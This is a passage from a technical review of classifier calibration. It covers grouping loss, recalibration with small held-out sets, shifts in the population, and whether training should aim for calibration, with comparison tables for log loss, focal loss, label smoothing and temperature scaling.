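| Recalibrated: 0.75 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.165 | 0.1875 |
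| True probabilities: 0.6 and 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.165 | 0.165 |

The corrected model is perfectly calibrated, but its loss stays 0.0225 above the best possible. This gap is the variance of η within the group, since both values are 0.15 from 0.75. Fitting the correction on more data would not reduce it, because the model gives both kinds of case the same output.

The effect on decisions depends on the threshold for acting. If a false alarm has a decision loss of 4 and a miss has a loss of 1, acting minimizes expected loss only when the probability is above 0.8. Someone who believes the raw output always acts, with an average loss of 1. Someone who uses the corrected output never acts, with an average loss of 0.75. Someone who knew η would act only on the 0.9 cases, with an average loss of 0.5. Recalibration therefore removes half of the avoidable loss. With a threshold of 0.5, all three would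 always act, and neither the miscalibration nor the merging would increase the loss.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues give a general formula for the cost of miscalibration on a case. If the raw and corrected decisions differ, the cost is the sum of the two error costs times the distance between c and the threshold, and if they agree, it is zero. Here it is 5 × 0.05 = 0.25. The cost of grouping has no such formula because it depends on how many of the hidden probabilities lie across the threshold, so they give upper and lower bounds instead. For example, if the average is 0.75 and every η is at most 0.8, the variance within the group is at most 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.0375. A larger variance would prove that some cases lie above the threshold and that the shared output leads to wrong decisions. The variance in this example is 0.0225, which is too small to prove this, although it is true.

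Merging also destroys the ranking. The true probabilities in this example have an AUC of 0.70, while the merged output has an AUC of 0.50 before and after recalibration. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that a correction that never decreases leaves the AUC unchanged, apart from ties. If training has put two groups of cases in the wrong order, only a function that decreases somewhere can reverse them, and only if the two groups have different outputs.

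### Opposite errors inside one output

A loss that keeps different values of η apart can still produce a model with grouping loss, because the model may be too simple or may have learned the wrong features. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated cancer model that outputs 0.6. Half of the patients with this output might be certain to have cancer, while the other half have a 20% risk. The reliability diagram would look perfect even though the output is off by 0.4 for every one of these patients.

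Nobody can observe η, but one can test whether cases with the same output have different event probabilities. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use a small decision tree to split the cases in each bin by their features, then compare the event frequencies in the parts, using different cases from those that built the tree. If cases with an output of 0.7 split into equal parts with frequencies of 0.6 and 0.8, the grouping loss in that bin is at least 0.01. The true value can be higher because event probabilities may also vary within each part. They also subtract the variation from sampling noise and from putting different outputs in one bin, both of which would inflate the estimate.

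In tests of 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, there was little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but most of the networks had a substantial amount on a collection of paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same objects. One network, ConvNeXt Tiny, was well calibrated on these renditions after isotonic regression, but it remained strongly overconfident in one part of the feature space and underconfident in another. A language model that sorted questions by topic likewise showed no sign of grouping loss on topics from its training but clear signs on new ones.

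Correcting such errors requires the features as well as the output. Multicalibration adjusts the predictions until they match the event frequency within each of many subgroups. One can also train a second model on top of the first, or fine-tune the original. In their later work on decisions, Perez-Lebel and colleagues found that they could use their estimates to predict which language tasks would see decisions improve more from fine-tuning than from recalibration. They suggest multicalibration as an alternative to fine-tuning that takes less computation.

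### Small calibration sets

A correction fitted on few cases can add more error than it removes. Suppose the event happens in 75% of the cases with a certain output, and we estimate this frequency from n held-out cases. The estimate has an expected squared error of 0.1875/n. Replacing the output with the estimate lowers the expected squared loss only if this error is smaller than the square of the gap between the output and 0.75. For this one output, a gap of 0.05 requires more than 75 cases, and a gap of 0.02 requires about 470.

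This explains why methods with few parameters do well when the original miscalibration is small. Platt scaling uses all the cases to estimate two numbers, whereas binning with 15 bins estimates 15 numbers, each from a fifteenth of the cases. But methods with many parameters can also do well. In the experiments with several classes in *CalArena*, the best method had as many parameters as ordinary matrix scaling, which barely improved on a single temperature. The best method did better because it penalized large parameters, with a penalty that depended on the numbers of cases and classes. Boosted trees also improved as correction methods when the researchers made them smaller and forced them to be non-decreasing functions.

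The theory is less encouraging about sample sizes. The regularised training that Fujisawa and Futami study can also recalibrate a model, using the model's output as the only feature. Their stronger guarantee, which failed with several features, holds here for the Laplace kernel. But if the kernel and the weights are at most 1 in size, one term of the bound is 30/√n, so guaranteeing a smooth calibration error of 0.1 takes more than 90,000 cases. Corrections work with far fewer cases in practice, but no theorem of this kind proves it.

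### Changes in the population

A correction is fitted to the population that supplied the held-out cases. If η stays the same for given features and only the mix of cases changes, a one-to-one correction such as λ remains right, because each output still corresponds to one true probability. The correction for merged cases becomes wrong, because it averages their true probabilities over the old mix. If the share of cases with η = 0.6 rises from half to 80%, the right replacement for an output of 1 falls from 0.75 to 0.66.

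If a disease becomes rarer but the features of people with it and of people without it stay the same, a constant shift in the log-odds restores calibration. For example, if a model was calibrated where 20% of patients had the disease and is then used in a clinic where 5% do, its predicted odds should be divided by 4.75, so an output of 0.5 becomes 0.17.

Other changes have no such formula. In *Calibration in One Go*, Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026) fitted a temperature on clean images and tested it on corrupted ones. For a ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10, it lowered the log loss from 0.64 to 0.38 on clean images and from 2.03 to 1.19 on corrupted ones. Even with the temperature, the loss was about three times as high on corrupted images as on clean ones. Part of this difference comes from accuracy, which fell from 90.5% to 74.3% and which no temperature can change.

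### Should training aim for calibration at all?

If a simple correction can remove miscalibration afterwards, training could concentrate on separating the cases. Berta and colleagues argue for this in *Rethinking Early Stopping*. Since stopping at the lowest held-out loss is a compromise between calibration error and refinement error, they propose to "refine, then calibrate". Their method fits a temperature on the held-out cases after each pass through the data and records the loss that remains. It then keeps the version of the model with the lowest remaining loss and applies the temperature fitted to it.

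In a theoretical analysis of logistic regression on two bell-shaped classes, the size of the weights sets how confident the model is, and their direction sets how well it separates the classes. The model is calibrated only when its confidence matches how well it separates the classes, and nothing in training forces this match. Rescaling the weights, which is the same as temperature scaling, corrects the confidence without changing the separation. In the same analysis, choosing the amount of regularisation by refinement error lowered the final log loss by 2% in one example and by up to 25% in others.

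The experiments mostly support the proposal. On three image datasets, with ten runs for each of two networks, the method gave a lower log loss than ordinary stopping followed by temperature scaling. On tabular data, it helped on most of the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 cases, but the results were noisier on smaller datasets. Berta and colleagues acknowledge that the method can overfit a small validation set because it uses the same cases to choose the model and to fit the temperature.

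Berta and colleagues still train their networks on log loss and change only the stopping rule, so their result is not an argument for non-proper losses. But it suggests judging a non-proper training loss by the loss that remains after recalibration. They cite a 2021 study by Wang, Feng and Zhang, which found that changing the training loss improved calibration before recalibration but not after it.

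In a newer comparison, Horowitz and Gal trained models with log loss, focal loss and label smoothing, tuned each method on held-out log loss, and fitted a temperature to every model. The table gives the test log loss after temperature scaling.

| Data and model | Log loss | Focal loss | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.186 | 0.181 | 0.219 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.158 | 0.157 | 0.183 |
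| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.849 | 0.845 | 0.895 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.807 | 0.768 | 0.837 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1.442 | 1.495 | 1.456 |
| Helena (table) | 2.562 | 2.591 | 2.550 |
| Jannis (table) | 0.712 | 0.758 | 0.716 |
| Covertype (table) | 0.248 | 0.293 | 0.259 |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 0.731 | 0.707 | 0.636 |

Focal loss did better than log loss in five of the nine settings, but the difference exceeded the variation between runs only for the WideResNet on CIFAR-100. It did worse on all three tabular datasets, by 18% on Covertype. Label smoothing beat log loss only on Helena and on the text data. Some of these deficits may come from distortion that a temperature cannot remove. A temperature matches the inverse of focal loss less closely when there are several classes, and it does not match the inverse of label smoothing at all. Whatever the cause, the usual recipe of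 training with a non-proper loss and then fitting a temperature does not reliably improve on log loss.

The Tiny-ImageNet result contradicts Komisarenko and Kull, who found focal loss better on that dataset after temperature scaling. Their networks had a much higher log loss, about 2.0 to 2.2, so they had probably overfitted more, and focal loss helps most when networks overfit.

Temperature scaling also removed most of the differences in ECE. The methods that Horowitz and Gal compared on CIFAR had ECEs of 2.2 to 6.3 percentage points before recalibration and 0.5 to 1.1 after it.

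In the *CalArena* results, corrections with two or three parameters were enough to win on yes/no events, and adding more parameters without a suitable penalty helped little. This counts against the argument in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) that corrections applied after training have too few parameters to do much. Because of that argument, the paper trains for separation and calibration together, aiming to produce calibrated probabilities directly.

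Kalampalikis and colleagues make a better case for it. They train the network and the correction together, on the same cases and with ordinary log loss, but let the correction learn more slowly. In their simplest version, the correction is the network's own last layer, so the only change from standard training is a lower learning rate for that layer. This leaves the ideal minimiser unchanged but alters the path that training takes and, apparently, how much the network overfits.

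| Test | Standard training | With a temperature | Slower last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, log loss | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-100, log loss | 2.98 | 1.78 | 1.08 |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 65.0% | 65.0% | 70.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, log loss | 2.03 | 1.19 | 1.57 |
| 40 yes/no facial attributes, log loss | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

The gain on CIFAR-100 is large, but the baseline is weak. Horowitz and Gal's smaller ResNet-50 had a log loss of 0.88 on the same dataset with standard training and no correction. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the slower last layer did worse than temperature scaling and had lower accuracy (68.8% against 74.3%). The facial attributes are the most relevant test for yes/no models, and the slower last layer had a lower squared loss than temperature scaling on 32 of the 40, although the average differences were small.

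The two approaches can be combined by training with a slower last layer, stopping when the refinement error is lowest and then fitting a temperature. Joint training is most attractive when labelled cases are scarce, because it sets none aside for the correction. But checking that it worked still requires held-out cases, and fitting one or two parameters to some of those takes little extra effort.
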